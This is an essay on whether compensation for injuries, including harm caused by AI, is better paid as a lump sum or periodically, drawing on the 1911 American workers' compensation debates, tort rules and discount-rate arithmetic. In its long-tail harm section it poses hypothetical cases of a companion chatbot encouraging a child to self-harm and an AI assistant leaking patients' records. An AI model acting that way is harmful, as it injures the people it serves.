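# Lump-sum or periodic payment for AI-caused harm: lessons from the 1911 workers' compensation debate and structured settlements

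## How compensation for an injury can be paid

Compensation for a personal injury can be paid as a lump sum or in periodic payments. A lump sum is a single payment that settles both past and future loss. Periodic payments are made at intervals for a fixed term, for life or for as long as the disability lasts. Courts in the English-speaking world have ordered lump sums for more than three centuries, while workers' compensation and social insurance schemes usually pay at least part of the compensation weekly or monthly.

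Choosing between a lump sum and periodic payments is difficult for harm caused by artificial intelligence, because the injured person may need money for fifty years and the firm that built the system may be only five years old. Two American examples are relevant. Around 1911, as states wrote their first workers' compensation laws, reformers argued over whether injured workers should get pensions or lump sums. From the 1970s, lawyers and insurers adopted structured settlements, which pay an injury claim over time, usually from an annuity (an insurer takes a sum now and pays out a regular income later). In both cases, the payer is the party that owes the compensation, and the recipient is the injured person or dependant who receives it.

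### Tort, settlement and no-fault schemes

In January 1978, a loading helper named Pfeifer slipped on snow and ice while carrying a heavy pump across a coal barge near Pittsburgh. The injury left him permanently unable to do his old job. He then received or sought payment through two separate systems. *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer* (1983), a US Supreme Court decision, describes both.

One was a no-fault scheme, which pays for defined injuries without proof that anyone was careless. A federal statute for harbor workers made Pfeifer's employer liable for compensation "irrespective of fault as a cause for the injury", and he had received $33,079 by the time of trial. The other was a claim in tort, a civil wrong other than a breach of contract for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. Pfeifer sued the company for negligence, the most common tort, because it had left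 the ice on the barge. The trial court awarded him $275,881 after subtracting what the no-fault scheme had already paid.

Pfeifer was unusually lucky to have both a no-fault payment and a tort claim. No-fault schemes generally take away the right to sue the employer in exchange for a payment that is easier to get, and he kept that right only because his employer also owned the vessel.

A tort claimant usually has to prove more than a workers' compensation claimant but can recover more. According to the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on Personal Injuries* (1996), the claimant must generally show that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused them damage, though some rules, including those for defective products, create liability without fault. Damages should then restore the claimant, as far as money can, to their position before the accident, which includes paying for future lost wages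 and care.

Almost all personal injury cases are settled rather than decided by a judge (Lewis 2006, *The Politics and Economics of Tort Law*). In a settlement, the claimant gives up the claim in return for money. Court rules still matter because each side bargains based on what it expects a judge would do, but the two sides can agree on a payment schedule that a judge might have no power to impose.

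Most of these claims are also small, and the form of payment hardly matters for them. Lewis cites a 1978 British royal commission's finding that only 7.5% of cases involved any future financial loss. But British insurers estimated in 2002 that the 1% of cases worth £100,000 or more accounted for 32% of all compensation. The argument over lump sums and pensions therefore concerns a small number of badly hurt people and about a third of the money.

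### The once-and-for-all rule

Under the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, a court assesses damages once and the payer hands them over in a lump sum. The Law Reform Commission traces the rule to *Fitter v Veal*, an English case of 1701. A man who had already won damages for an injury sued again after losing part of his skull, and the judges refused his claim. According to one report of the case, quoted in Veitch's *Cosmetic Reform*, the man was himself to blame for having been "so hasty" in suing. In *Brunsden v Humphrey*, decided in 1884, Lord Justice Bowen treated it as beyond doubt that someone who has recovered damages for a bodily injury cannot sue again over further injuries from the same negligent act, even if they only came to light later.

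A lump sum is final for both sides. *Lump Sum Payments*, a short guide from Louisiana State University's law school, notes that the payer cannot ask for a refund if the recipient turns out not to need the money. Because neither side can revisit the amount later, the claimant has reason to overstate the loss and the defendant has reason to understate it.

Veitch, writing in the early 1980s, suggested that judges probably settled on the lump sum partly because they wanted lawsuits to end, did not want to review old awards, and wanted to protect the recipient in case the wrongdoer died or went broke. Veitch thought the last reason was nearly obsolete, since by then an insurance company stood behind most defendants. But it still applies when the defendant has too little insurance, as a young firm might.

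The rule requires courts to assess damages only once and to award them as a single payment, but only the first requirement follows from *Fitter v Veal*. A court could set a thirty-year pension once and never revise it. Canadian juries did roughly this in the early twentieth century, awarding fixed-term annuities to a widow in Saskatchewan and to six children in Quebec. Appeal courts overturned both awards, and in the Quebec case the Privy Council in London called the form of the damages "quite improper and illegal". In 1938 an English judge remarked that a secured pension seemed the fairest way to compensate the claimant before him, but he awarded a lump sum because he could not order a pension unless both parties consented.

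British judges gained the power to order periodic payments only in 2005. The US Supreme Court observed in Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer that an award for lost earnings could in theory be paid periodically, but that American courts had traditionally awarded a lump sum.

### Three choices that look like one

"Lump sum or pension?" sounds like a single question. It bundles together three:

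- when someone fixes the amount;
- when the payer parts with the money;
- when the recipient gets it.

These questions all have the same answer under an ordinary tort judgment, which is probably why people treat them as one question, but their answers differ under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fixing the amount | Payer parts with the money | Recipient gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort judgment | Once, at trial | Once | Once |
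| Structured settlement with an annuity | Once, in the agreement | Once, to buy the annuity | At intervals, for a term or for life |
| Periodic payments from the payer's own funds | Once, as a yearly sum or a formula | Year by year | Year by year |
| Reviewable award | At the start, and again if the recipient's condition changes | Year by year | Year by year |
| Interim payment with later assessment | In two steps | In two sums | In two sums |

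In a structured settlement, the payer pays once and can close its books, while the recipient gets a check every month. The argument against pensions that a company should not carry a debt for forty years is therefore a reason for the payer to pay all at once, but not a reason to give the recipient a lump sum.

Each choice also shifts a different risk. If the payer keeps the money and pays it out year by year, the recipient depends on the payer surviving. A recipient who gets everything at once has to invest it and make it last. If nobody can revise the amount, whoever is hurt by a wrong forecast has to accept the result, whether the money is paid as a lump sum or a pension.

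When a British judge orders periodic payments, the court fixes a formula rather than a total, because the payments rise with inflation and can last until the recipient dies. Lewis found that government departments pressed hardest for this reform. Public bodies such as the National Health Service gained on cash flow because they could pay from each year's budget instead of finding a large sum at once. Private insurers, by Lewis's account, faced higher costs.

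### What a stream of payments is worth today

To swap a stream of payments for one sum, in either direction, someone has to work out its present value: the sum needed today to fund the stream at a stated rate of return. The formula is

PV = sum of C/(1+r)^t, for t = 1 to n

where C is the yearly payment, r the yearly rate of return (the discount rate), t the number of years until a given payment and n the number of payments.

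Suppose a recipient needs $50,000 a year for 30 years, starting a year from now, and safe investments earn 3% a year after inflation. The first payment costs $50,000/1.03, or about $48,500 today. The thirtieth costs $50,000/1.03^30, or about $20,600, because that money has three decades to grow. All thirty cost about $980,000 today, less than the $1.5 million the recipient will draw. In the first year the fund earns about $29,400, and the other $20,600 comes out of capital. The capital shrinks faster each year, and the last withdrawal empties the account. The sum is meant to run out. An Irish judge whom the Law Reform Commission quotes described the right sum as one that "is exhausted at the end of the period".

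The 3% is a real rate, meaning a return over and above inflation, so the $50,000 keeps its buying power. The same Irish judge had government bonds paying 15% and inflation running at 12.5%, and took the difference, 2.5%, as the rate. (Dividing 1.15 by 1.125 gives the more exact answer of 2.2%. Courts tend to live with the discrepancy.)

Small changes in the rate do a lot. So does the length of the stream, which for lifetime care means the recipient's life expectancy. Here is the same $50,000 a year under other assumptions:

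| Real rate of return | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 1% | $902,000 | $1,290,000 | $1,642,000 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $980,000 | $1,156,000 |
| 5% | $623,000 | $769,000 | $858,000 |

Nobody knows which discount rate is right. In Pfeifer's case, the US Supreme Court said that the rate should reflect "the best and safest investments", because a worker should not have to gamble to replace a lost wage. It declined to pick a single method, but said that in harbor workers' suits of this kind it would accept a real rate from 1% to 3% if the trial judge explained the choice. In the 30-year example, the award is $310,000 larger at 1% than at 3%. Alaska and Pennsylvania had gone further by not discounting at all, on the theory that inflation, alone or combined with wage growth, would cancel out the interest. The US Supreme Court later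 held that telling a jury to do this was an error in federal railroad-injury cases. Australia's High Court had adopted 2% and Canada's Supreme Court had recommended 7%, which would make the same loss worth $1.12 million in Australia and $620,000 in Canada.

In England and Wales, a minister sets the discount rate, and it has changed a good deal. The claimant in the Court of Appeal case *Swift v Carpenter* (2020) had lost a foot and was 43 at trial, with a life expectancy of about 46 more years. The rate was then -0.75%, on the assumption that a cautious investor would earn less than inflation, so the two sides agreed to multiply each pound of yearly loss by 55.02, more than the number of years she was expected to live. The rate later rose to -0.25% and then, from January 2025, to 0.5%, as New Law Journal's *Discount rate reset cuts long-term lump sum damages* reported. At 0.5%, the multiplier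 for 46 years is roughly 41. Someone with her life expectancy and a need of £50,000 a year would get about £2.05 million, compared with £2.75 million at -0.75%.

In *Personal Injury Discount Rate*, Mahmood (2024), the minister who chose 0.5%, called any single rate a "relatively blunt instrument". Expert advisers had modeled three typical recipients, all properly advised, who invested for 20, 40 and 60 years. At 0.5%, each had at least a roughly 55% chance of ending up with enough and up to a 25% chance of falling significantly short. Two of the three had at least a 40% chance of getting 120% or more of what they needed. In the $50,000 example, a recipient who counts on a 3% return but earns 1% runs out of money after about 22 years.

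Life expectancy is no easier to predict. The National SCI Statistical Center's *Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury Facts and Figures at a Glance* (2024) draws on a database of almost 37,000 Americans with spinal cord injuries. It puts the average remaining life expectancy of a 20-year-old who depends on a ventilator at 9 years, counting from the first day after the injury. For those who survive the first year, the average is 15.6 years. A court's estimate would therefore depend on when it assessed damages. A lump sum based on either average leaves money over if the recipient dies early and may run out if the recipient lives longer than expected. Payments for life move that risk from the recipient to the payer, or to an insurer that can spread it over thousands of people.

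### Long-tail harm

Long-tail harm appears, or continues to cause loss, years after the event that caused it. AI systems could cause it in quite different ways, and the formula works much better for some of these than for others.

Suppose a driverless car breaks a 25-year-old's neck. The injury is obvious on the first day, but the bills continue for life. For the most severe paralysis, the National SCI Statistical Center puts average health and living costs at about $1.37 million in the first year and $238,000 in each later year. At a 2% discount rate, the lifetime total is $6.1 million for someone injured at 25 and $3.3 million for someone injured at 50. These figures exclude lost wages. In this case the annual cost, C, is known fairly well, and the doubt is mostly about the discount rate, r, and the number of years, n.

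Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a 13-year-old to self-harm. The child may recover within a year, or may leave school, need treatment on and off into middle age and never hold a steady job. A court working out an adult's lost earnings starts from the wage at the time of injury, as it did with Pfeifer, but a 13-year-old has no wage, so C itself is a guess until the child grows up.

Suppose an AI assistant leaks a patient's medical and identity records. Nothing happens for six years, until somebody uses the records for blackmail or to take out loans in the patient's name. In the week of the leak, a reasonable estimate of C might be close to zero, so a patient who settled then would have received very little. Whether the patient could sue again is arguable. In *Brunsden v Humphrey*, a cab driver who had first claimed only for his damaged cab was allowed to sue again for his bodily injury,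 because the court treated it as a separate cause of action. A patient might make the same argument about a leak and a later fraud, unless the settlement released all future claims, as settlements often do.

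## The American debate over pensions and lump sums, 1909 to 1913

In 1909, most American workers hurt on the job could get compensation only by suing their employer for negligence. Even a careless employer could often defeat the claim by showing that the worker had been careless too, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had accepted the danger by taking the job. Over the next few years, many states replaced these suits with workers' compensation, and each had to decide how long to pay workers who could never work again.

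### Why states gave up on lawsuits

New York's legislature set up a commission on workplace accidents in 1909. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (Werner, 1911), the state's highest court quoted the commission's four complaints about lawsuits over these accidents. The commission said that lawsuits were wasteful and uncertain, and set workers against employers. They satisfied only the people who ignored their legal rights and shared the cost informally. They worked worst in dangerous trades. Workers in those trades also could not afford enough accident insurance, so a serious accident often left the family in need.

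At a conference in Chicago in June 1910, speakers estimated how much of what employers paid out reached the worker (National Conference on Workmen's Compensation for Industrial Accidents, *Proceedings, Third National Conference Workmen's Compensation for Industrial Accidents*, 1910). Amos Saunders, a member of the Massachusetts commission, said perhaps 17% to 25% did. A. W. Sanborn, who chaired Wisconsin's commission, thought about 60% was wasted, which would leave the worker 40%. Joseph Parks, a weaver who sat in the Massachusetts legislature, said a case took about two years to come to court, and the family had no wage in the meantime.

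Sherman Kingsley, who ran the United Charities of Chicago, presented charts showing that fifty families in ten cities who had each lost a man in an ordinary workplace accident had received a total of $8,749, or about $175 per family. Fifty families bereaved by the mine disaster at Cherry, Illinois, which had filled the newspapers for weeks, received $1,800 each. Kingsley got the ordinary cases from relief societies, so they probably included too many families who had received little or nothing. He also described a permanently disabled man who won $22,500 in court but, after years of appeals, had received none of it.

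### A limited sum or a pension

The conference brought together state commissioners, employers, union leaders, insurers and charity workers. On the second morning the organizers allowed twenty minutes for each of eight questions and five minutes for each speaker. One question was whether compensation should be "a limited sum or a pension plan".

A limited sum could be either a lump sum or weekly payments that stopped after a set number of years or at a set total. The delegates were therefore choosing among a lump sum, periodic payments with a cutoff, and periodic payments for as long as the disability lasted, and they argued mostly about the cutoff.

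H. V. Mercer, the Minnesota lawyer who presided, had circulated a draft law to provoke discussion. It gave a permanently disabled worker 60% of wages for five years, up to a total of $3,000, with extra for lost limbs or eyes. Parks had said that cotton mill workers in Fall River averaged about $7 a week. Under the basic scale, one of them would have received $4.20 a week for five years, or $1,092 in total. Henry Bullock, who represented Indiana's unions, complained that the worker gave up 40% of the wage for five years and all of it afterward. Most of the workers concerned were between 20 and 45, so they could live for many years after the payments ended.

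Miles Dawson, an insurance actuary from New York, wanted payments to last as long as the disability did. He thought the drafters were too cautious because they assumed each employer would pay the pension personally and because they overestimated the cost. Experience abroad, he argued, showed that almost all employers would insure, and an insurance company could keep paying for decades if it charged the right premium and set aside enough money for the payments it had promised. As for the cost, Dawson said few totally disabled workers were still alive after five years, and those few needed the money more than ever. He called it "fundamentally shortsighted" to stop paying a worker after five years for being "so unfortunate as still to live".

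He made the same case for paying widows throughout widowhood and orphans throughout childhood. But he did not want a pension for everyone. When Charles McCarthy, who ran Wisconsin's legislative reference library, asked about minor injuries, Dawson pointed to Austria, which paid an annuity only to people who had lost at least 20% of their earning power and gave a lump sum to those with smaller impairments.

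Dawson offered no figures for his claim that longer payments would add very little to the total cost. The number of survivors alone could not confirm it, because a few workers who live a long time can add a lot to the cost. For example, if 100 workers are totally disabled, each is due $10 a week, or $520 a year. If 90 of them die after two years and ten live for 25, a five-year cutoff would cost about $120,000, ignoring interest. Payment for life would cost about $224,000, nearly twice as much. Dawson could still have been right about the total cost of a compensation law if most of the money went to shorter and milder injuries, as it might have in a state with many cotton mills.

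### The employer's unknown bill

James Lowell, who chaired the Massachusetts commission, agreed with Dawson that a pension was better for an injured worker who needed one, and said every man in the room would agree. But he objected that nobody could tell an employer what pensions would cost, because one disabled worker might live five years and another twenty-five. That difference might decide whether the whole scheme was affordable.

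At $10 a week, payments to Lowell's two workers would total $2,600 and $13,000. He thought employers minded the larger sum less than not knowing which one they would have to pay. If the law provided a pension at all, it would need a time limit, at least at first.

Lowell worried about cost partly because Massachusetts was a factory state, where a useful law had to cover nearly every trade, including those that competed with mills in other states. He expected that a scale of payments like England's would make insurance six to eight times as expensive in the lighter trades. He also understood that pensions in Germany, Austria and England had all cost much more than those countries had calculated.

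Dawson replied that reliable tables existed for calculating premiums and reserves for the disabled, widows and orphans. W. H. Allport, a doctor on an Illinois commission, also thought the length of payment was "purely an actuarial matter" that insurers would work out. He read out the English act of 1906, under which payments lasted as long as the disability, though an employer could apply after six months to replace them with a lump sum.

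McCarthy had just spent some months studying the German and English systems. Some English county judges told him they were doing everything they could to prevent lump sums, which they considered a bad practice. He found no movement in either country to limit how long a worker could be paid. People there understood that somebody would have to support the worker in the end, and the laws were partly meant to keep injured people off poor relief. An employer could ask any insurance company for a rate, and the company would take care of an injured worker for life.

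Lowell wanted a certain cost for the employer and Dawson wanted a lasting income for the worker, and insurance could in principle provide both. The employer would pay a known premium each year, and the insurer would take the risk that a particular worker lived to be 80. A time limit on payments also makes the employer's cost more certain, but it leaves the worker with the risk of outliving the payments.

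Much then depended on whether employers would insure. The evidence at the conference was mixed. Allport said that no employer in England carried its own risk, but George Gillette, a Minnesota manufacturer just back from Europe, wrote in a letter that about 25% of the risks in France were uninsured. Dawson himself expected some very large plants to carry their own risk.

Employers who asked for certainty were not always asking for certainty about pensions. G. A. Ranney of International Harvester, which made farm machinery, said the fifty or more large employers he had talked to wanted to know definitely what accidents would cost them, but he was arguing against a rule that would let a worker sue, lose, and then claim compensation anyway. At an earlier conference in Washington, in January 1910, Sanborn had quoted a large manufacturer who would pay 20% or 25% more if the amount were definite.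 That manufacturer might have accepted a generous pension if an insurer covered it for a fixed premium, or he might equally have preferred a cutoff.

### New York's compromise

New York was the only state at the June conference with a finished law to defend. Its compulsory act covered eight especially dangerous trades. Henry Seager, an economist on the New York commission, explained the schedule:

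- a disabled worker received at most $10 a week, for no more than eight years even if the disability was permanent;
- the family of a worker who died received at most four years' wages, and never more than $3,000.

An employer could therefore owe one disabled worker at most $4,160 in weekly payments. For deaths, the commission chose a lump sum over continuing payments. Insurance companies quoted rates before the commission settled on the schedule, and Seager said their actuaries could do this easily because the schedule was definite.

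Seager said the commission had limited payments to eight years on "grounds of expediency", because uncertainty about the cost was turning people against the bill. He thought vaguer rules, which would let payments fit each case, would have been better for the community. But eight of the fourteen commissioners were legislators, and New York was going first. Every country with such a law had needed to amend it later, and the commission expected New York to amend its law too.

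The commission was similarly cautious in its choice of trades. Crystal Eastman, its secretary, said it had started with industries such as building and railroads, where New York employers mostly competed with one another. It left out manufacturers because they would have fought the bill. Seager warned that a law covering every trade from the start would have had to set much lower compensation.

This compromise hurt workers, since someone disabled at 25 would receive their last check at 33. John Mitchell, a labor leader on the commission, reported that New York's workers were already unhappy with payments of half their wages and had recently asked for full wages.

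### When the employer might not last

Payments over several years were worth little if the employer went out of business. Bullock raised this objection to Mercer's draft, asking, "How are we to know that the employers will remain solvent for five years?" He said that if the law did not provide a lump sum, it should provide some security. Frank Buchanan, a structural iron worker from Chicago, said that employers with no money of their own already defaulted on damages. Some carried liability insurance, but the injured worker could not collect on it through the courts.

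Mercer returned to the problem at the end of the session on pensions. He asked what would happen to a pension if the corporation paying it dissolved or its charter expired, and suggested that perhaps a court should be able to approve a lump sum when a firm wanted to close.

Dawson answered that the firm would buy an annuity from an insurance company to cover the payments. Mercer asked about a big company that had been insuring itself. McCarthy said this was an actuarial matter too, and that German mutual companies, which employers owned jointly, had to keep a reserve in case they went out of business.

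Dawson's answer works for a solvent firm that closes in an orderly way, but a bankrupt firm has no money to buy an annuity. McCarthy's example did not help, because Mercer had asked about a single company and a German mutual spread its risk over many. Nobody pursued the point, and Mercer moved the meeting on to whether courts or arbitration boards should run the system.

New York had a partial remedy for default. Seager explained that if an employer missed a disability payment, the recipient could immediately sue for a lump sum. The rule gave reluctant employers a good reason to pay on time and spared workers from suing again over every missed check. It helped much less when an employer had run out of money, because a judgment for the full amount might be as hard to collect as the weekly payments.

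Sanborn said Wisconsin was considering a different protection, which would give the worker's claim "an absolute lien" on all the employer's property. A lien is a legal claim on particular assets that the owner cannot remove by spending or selling them. The provision was still tentative, and he did not explain whether the worker would be paid before a bank that had already lent money against the employer's factory.

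### Hardly anyone mentioned thrift

No speaker in the session on limited sums and pensions argued that injured workers would squander a lump sum, though a modern reader might expect the case for pensions to rest on that fear.

Six people spoke in the session, and Seager returned to the subject in the next one. Dawson, Lowell, Allport and Seager mostly argued about how much long-running payments would cost and whether anyone could predict it. Mercer asked about dissolving firms. William Moulton, of the Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Company, described the company's plan, which paid a widow $12 a month and $1 for each child for five years or until she remarried. He explained that after five years the children should be old enough to support the family. He also thought disabled men should be paid at least monthly, but did not say why.

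Two remarks relate indirectly to thrift. The English judges McCarthy mentioned may have disliked lump sums because they had seen people waste them, but McCarthy did not say so. The English act that Allport read out let courts order a lump sum to be invested for the recipient, which suggests Parliament had some doubts about giving recipients the cash directly.

When speakers did worry that injured workers would run out of money, they blamed the law for ending payments too early. Dawson and McCarthy both expected charity or poor relief to cover the cost. Their argument would also apply to workers who spent carefully.

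The recorded dispute was therefore mainly about cost certainty and much less about the employer's solvency. The exchange was short, and most participants were drafting bills and trying to get them past employers, so they discussed what employers would accept. It is weak evidence of what judges thought when a widow asked for a lump sum.

### What the 1911 acts chose

The state commissions met again in Chicago on November 10–12, 1910. *Notes on Workmen's Compensation* (Preston, Watrous and Doten, 1911) lists delegates from eight states, including New York, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Illinois, and reports that the meeting was closed to the public and the press. The laws that followed still differed a good deal.

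New York's compulsory act did not last long enough to test its compensation schedule. The state's highest court struck it down on March 24, 1911, in the Ives case. Judge Werner called the act "plainly revolutionary" because an employer who had done nothing wrong would have to pay. The court held that this took the employer's property without due process of law. It objected to liability without fault, so the objection would have applied equally if the act had provided lifetime pensions or paid every worker a lump sum.

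Eleven days later, New Jersey's governor approved a compensation law. According to Rhodes's *Workmen's Compensation* (1917), it was the first general compensation law in the country to withstand a constitutional challenge and take effect. The law, *An act prescribing the liability of an employer to make compensation* (1911), avoided New York's problem by including an "elective schedule", which employers and workers could decline. Wisconsin and Illinois also let employers stay out. Boyd's treatise on the new laws (1913) included the form Illinois employers used to give notice that they were declining.

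The Washington State Legislature's *Relating to Compensation of Injured Workmen* (1911) abolished most negligence suits in hazardous work and created a state fund to pay compensation.

| Act | Employer's participation | Permanent total disability | Death, with a surviving widow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1910 (struck down in 1911) | Compulsory in eight dangerous trades | Half of wages, at most $10 a week, for up to 8 years | Lump sum of up to four years' wages, at most $3,000 |
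| New Jersey, 1911 | Elective | Half of wages, normally $5 to $10 a week, for up to 400 weeks | A share of wages for up to 300 weeks |
| Washington, 1911 | Compulsory in hazardous work, through a state fund | A monthly pension while the disability lasts: $20 for a single worker, up to $35 with dependents | $20 a month until death or remarriage, more with young children |
| Wisconsin, 1911 | Elective | 65% of wages until the total reaches four years' earnings | Up to four years' earnings, in installments unless the state board orders a lump sum |
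| Illinois, 1911 | Elective | Half of wages until the total equals the death benefit, then a smaller pension for life | Four years' earnings, between $1,500 and $3,500, in installments |

None of the four 1911 acts made a lump sum the normal payment for a worker who could never work again. The acts differed on when payments ended, which the delegates in Chicago had also disagreed about. If a worker lost all capacity to work at 25, payments would end at 31 in Wisconsin, after a little over six years, and at 32 in New Jersey, but would continue for life in Washington.

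Illinois compromised by paying a larger pension at first and a smaller one for life. A worker who had earned $700 a year would receive $350 a year for eight years, until the payments equaled the $2,800 death benefit. After that the pension fell to 8% of the death benefit, or $224 a year. The employer's largest payments had a definite end, and the worker still had a small income at 60.

Washington's law came closest to Dawson's proposal. Employers paid premiums into the fund according to their payroll and the danger of their trade. The fund held a reserve for each pension and carried the risk that a pensioner would live a long time, so employers did not have to predict how long any one worker would live. Washington also treated lesser injuries much as Dawson said Austria did, paying a worker with a permanent partial disability a lump sum of at most $1,500.

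The other three states mostly let employers choose between buying insurance and bearing the cost themselves. Lowell's concern about an unknown cost was more justified there, because a small employer without insurance might have to support a disabled worker out of its own revenue. A cutoff made more sense for that employer than for an insurer with thousands of policies, though the same limit applied to both.

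New York eventually abandoned the cutoff. Its voters amended the state constitution in November 1913 to permit a compulsory law, and the governor signed one the next month. The New York State Department of Labor's *The Workmen's Compensation Law of New York State* (1913) gave July 1, 1914, as the date compensation would begin. A permanently and totally disabled worker would receive two-thirds of wages for as long as the disability lasted, and a widow would receive a pension until she died or remarried. Employers in the covered trades had to insure or show the state that they could pay claims themselves.

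## Whether recipients spend a lump sum too quickly

The delegates in Chicago hardly mentioned thrift, but British politicians had worried about it for years, and American judges later gave it as a reason to refuse lump sums. The concern was both for recipients, who might waste the money and then have nothing to live on, and for taxpayers, who might have to support people whom an employer had already compensated.

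A law that restricts lump sums only to protect taxpayers could ignore a recipient who wastes an award but whose spouse can support them. If the law were meant to protect recipients from themselves, it would have to cover that person too, and someone would have to decide what counts as waste.

### Widows on poor relief

In 1905, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, a Welsh member named Osmond Williams asked the Home Secretary, Akers-Douglas, about a "great increase" in the number of compensated widows who needed poor relief, which a local property tax paid for. Williams wanted widows to get monthly payments. Akers-Douglas replied that a bill before Parliament would let county courts decide how a widow received her money.

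Hansard (1911) records a similar exchange from April 26, 1911, three weeks after New Jersey adopted its compensation law. Norton-Griffiths, a member of Parliament, complained that some people with large awards "frittered away" the money and ended up on poor relief. He wanted the Public Trustee or a similar body to hold the money and pay it out as recipients needed it. Winston Churchill answered that several Boards of Guardians, which ran poor relief, had passed a resolution asking for this. But courts already controlled dependents' money, so Churchill thought the problem could arise only when an adult worker exchanged weekly payments for a lump sum or won damages under an older law.

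Neither questioner gave a figure. The guardians met the widows who asked for relief, and had less reason to notice those who were living on their compensation. A widow who spent sensibly might also need relief if the award was too small.

The Illinois Supreme Court used both forms of the argument in *Illinois Zinc Co. v. Industrial Commission* (1934). Emma Johnson's husband had died of an injury at the company's works in November 1931, and she was due $4,000, paid at $10.58 a week for a little over seven years. She asked for $2,000 of it at once. The state's Industrial Commission agreed to a partial commutation, which would replace the last 113 weeks of payments with an immediate lump sum of $1,007.74. The company appealed.

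Johnson was 57 and had no income besides the compensation. She owned a five-room cottage with no mortgage, and somebody had told her that it needed a $400 roof and $200 of paint. She also owed about $130 for street paving, a furnace repair and a cemetery plot. The court refused her a lump sum. Once the company had paid it, the judges said, nobody could protect the money, and it "might be lost by unwise investments or be squandered". Dependents would then become "objects of charity and an additional burden upon the public". A lump sum was therefore the exception, and a recipient who wanted one had to prove that it served her best interests. Johnson had not shown that the person who priced the roof was qualified, or explained how she had spent $400 of her husband's life insurance.

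The court cited no evidence that she had wasted anything. With the lump sum, her weekly payments would have continued until the end of 1936. Refusing it gave her about two more years of income, until she was roughly 64. The award would then run out, and she would have to rely on her daughter's household or on relief. If the judges wanted to keep her off charity for life, the seven-year limit on payments was a bigger obstacle than the cost of the roof.

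### Assumptions about widows and wage earners

American reformers told stories about destitute widows mostly to show what happened to families who received too little. LAWCHA's *Workers' Worth* (2020), a labor history association's review of Nate Holdren's book on workplace injury, describes stories of widows who turned to "immorality" to feed their children and of children who left school to earn money. The loss of a wage is enough to explain both outcomes, even if the families squandered nothing. The fifty families whose cases Sherman Kingsley presented in Chicago had received about $175 each, which even a careful widow would soon have spent.

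States had a growing financial interest in how widows used their money. Orloff notes in *Gender in Early U.S. Social Policy* that most states created both workers' compensation and mothers' pensions between about 1900 and 1916. Mothers' pensions went only to women poor enough to pass a means or income test. A widow with $1,000 in the bank might fail that test but pass it after spending the money.

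Wage earners were not obviously careless about the future either. In the decades after the Civil War, workers' organizations responded to industrial accidents by founding a widespread system of cooperative insurance (Witt 2004, *The Accidental Republic*). Workers who paid into these funds gave up some of their wages for later protection. But this is weak evidence of how they would have handled several years' wages at once, a sum few of them had ever held.

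The best evidence about widows is a survey that two life insurance bodies published in 1971. The widows had received an average of $9,950 in death benefits two years earlier. Babener, in *Justifying the Structured Settlement Tax Subsidy*, reports that they had put 54% of the money into savings or investments, after paying final bills and other immediate expenses. The researchers called unwise spending "very much the exception". These widows had life insurance and were surveyed sixty years after the first compensation acts, so they may have been better at handling money than Emma Johnson's generation. But nobody seems to have had comparable figures when courts and legislators were making the rules.

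### The claim that 90% is gone in five years

A common claim about injury settlements is that 90% of recipients spend everything within five years. Babener, then a law student at New York University, tried to find the study behind it.

The earliest version of this claim that Babener found was in a 1978 newspaper article, which named no study but quoted a life insurance underwriter on "studies made by the insurance industry". These supposedly showed that a quarter of accident victims had nothing left after two months, half after one year, 70% after two years and 90% after five. In 1980 a lawyers' magazine repeated the claim, citing the article. In 1984 a law professor, Marcus Plant, quoted the magazine in a law review, and in 2006 a Pennsylvania court cited Plant for the view that "various studies" had shown the problem.

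Other writers relied on a California handbook for lawyers published by the Rutter Group. From 1984 to 2000, the handbook included figures that insurance industry statistics "reportedly show", but the publisher then dropped them. An article in the journal of the State Bar of Michigan misdescribed the 1992 edition as "a 1992 California study" of settlements in that state, and Plaintiff Magazine's *Making settlements last a lifetime* called it an insurance report.

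The Irish Law Reform Commission repeated the claim in 1996, along with similar figures from what it described as a Canadian insurance study. That study reportedly found that half the recipients had nothing left after one year, 70% after two and 90% after five. The 1978 article gave the same figures, so the Canadian study may just be the American claim attributed to the wrong country. Babener asked the Insurance Bureau of Canada for the study, but the bureau could not find it.

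An older figure comes from a 1929 meeting of workers' compensation officials, where a speaker said that over 90% of the 112 lump sums his agency had investigated had failed to accomplish their purpose. This figure at least refers to a real investigation, but it doesn't measure how quickly recipients spent the money. A worker who took a lump sum to open a shop and then bought a house instead would have counted as a failure.

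A former executive of the structured settlement industry's trade association told Babener he had spent years looking for the study and said, "I honestly believe it doesn't exist." He still expected a proper study to confirm the number. The association has asked writers to stop using the number, but *Dissipation of Lump Sums*, from the settlement broker Arcadia, repeats it as a commonly quoted statistic.

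No known study supports the 90% figure, but the belief behind it helped structured settlements win favorable tax treatment in 1982. Senator Max Baucus, introducing the bill, said that many successful litigants, particularly children, "have dissipated their awards in a few years".

### What researchers found when they asked

Recipients could still be spending too quickly even if the famous number is invented. Researchers have interviewed them several times since the 1930s, and Babener collected about a dozen of these surveys. Here are the more useful ones:

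| Survey | Recipients of lump sums | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1936 | 322 injured workers, paid $3,751 on average | 30% had any of the money left at the last interview |
| US railroads, 1947 | About 1,700 injury and death cases | Recipients had invested 54% to 67% of the money they had used |
| Michigan, 1959 | 341 injured workers, typically paid $2,000 to $2,500 | 68% had spent some of it on bills, rent and food |
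| New South Wales, 1983 | 263 accident victims, paid in 1976 | 47% were in a financially vulnerable position seven years later |
| Edinburgh, 1993 | 83 people who received at least £150,000 | No examples of reckless spending |
| Law Commission, 1994 | 761 accident victims, paid two to ten years earlier | 51% of those who received £100,000 or more still had about half or more |

Although 70% of the New York workers had nothing left, they had not necessarily wasted the money. The workers' cases had closed between 1930 and 1933, in the worst years of the Depression, and fewer than half had a job when the researchers interviewed them. They spent most on ordinary living expenses, which is what compensation for lost wages is for. The researchers judged that the workers had spent $60,000 to $70,000 unwisely, or 5% to 6% of the total. But they thought that in most cases the money would have lasted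 longer and done more good in installments.

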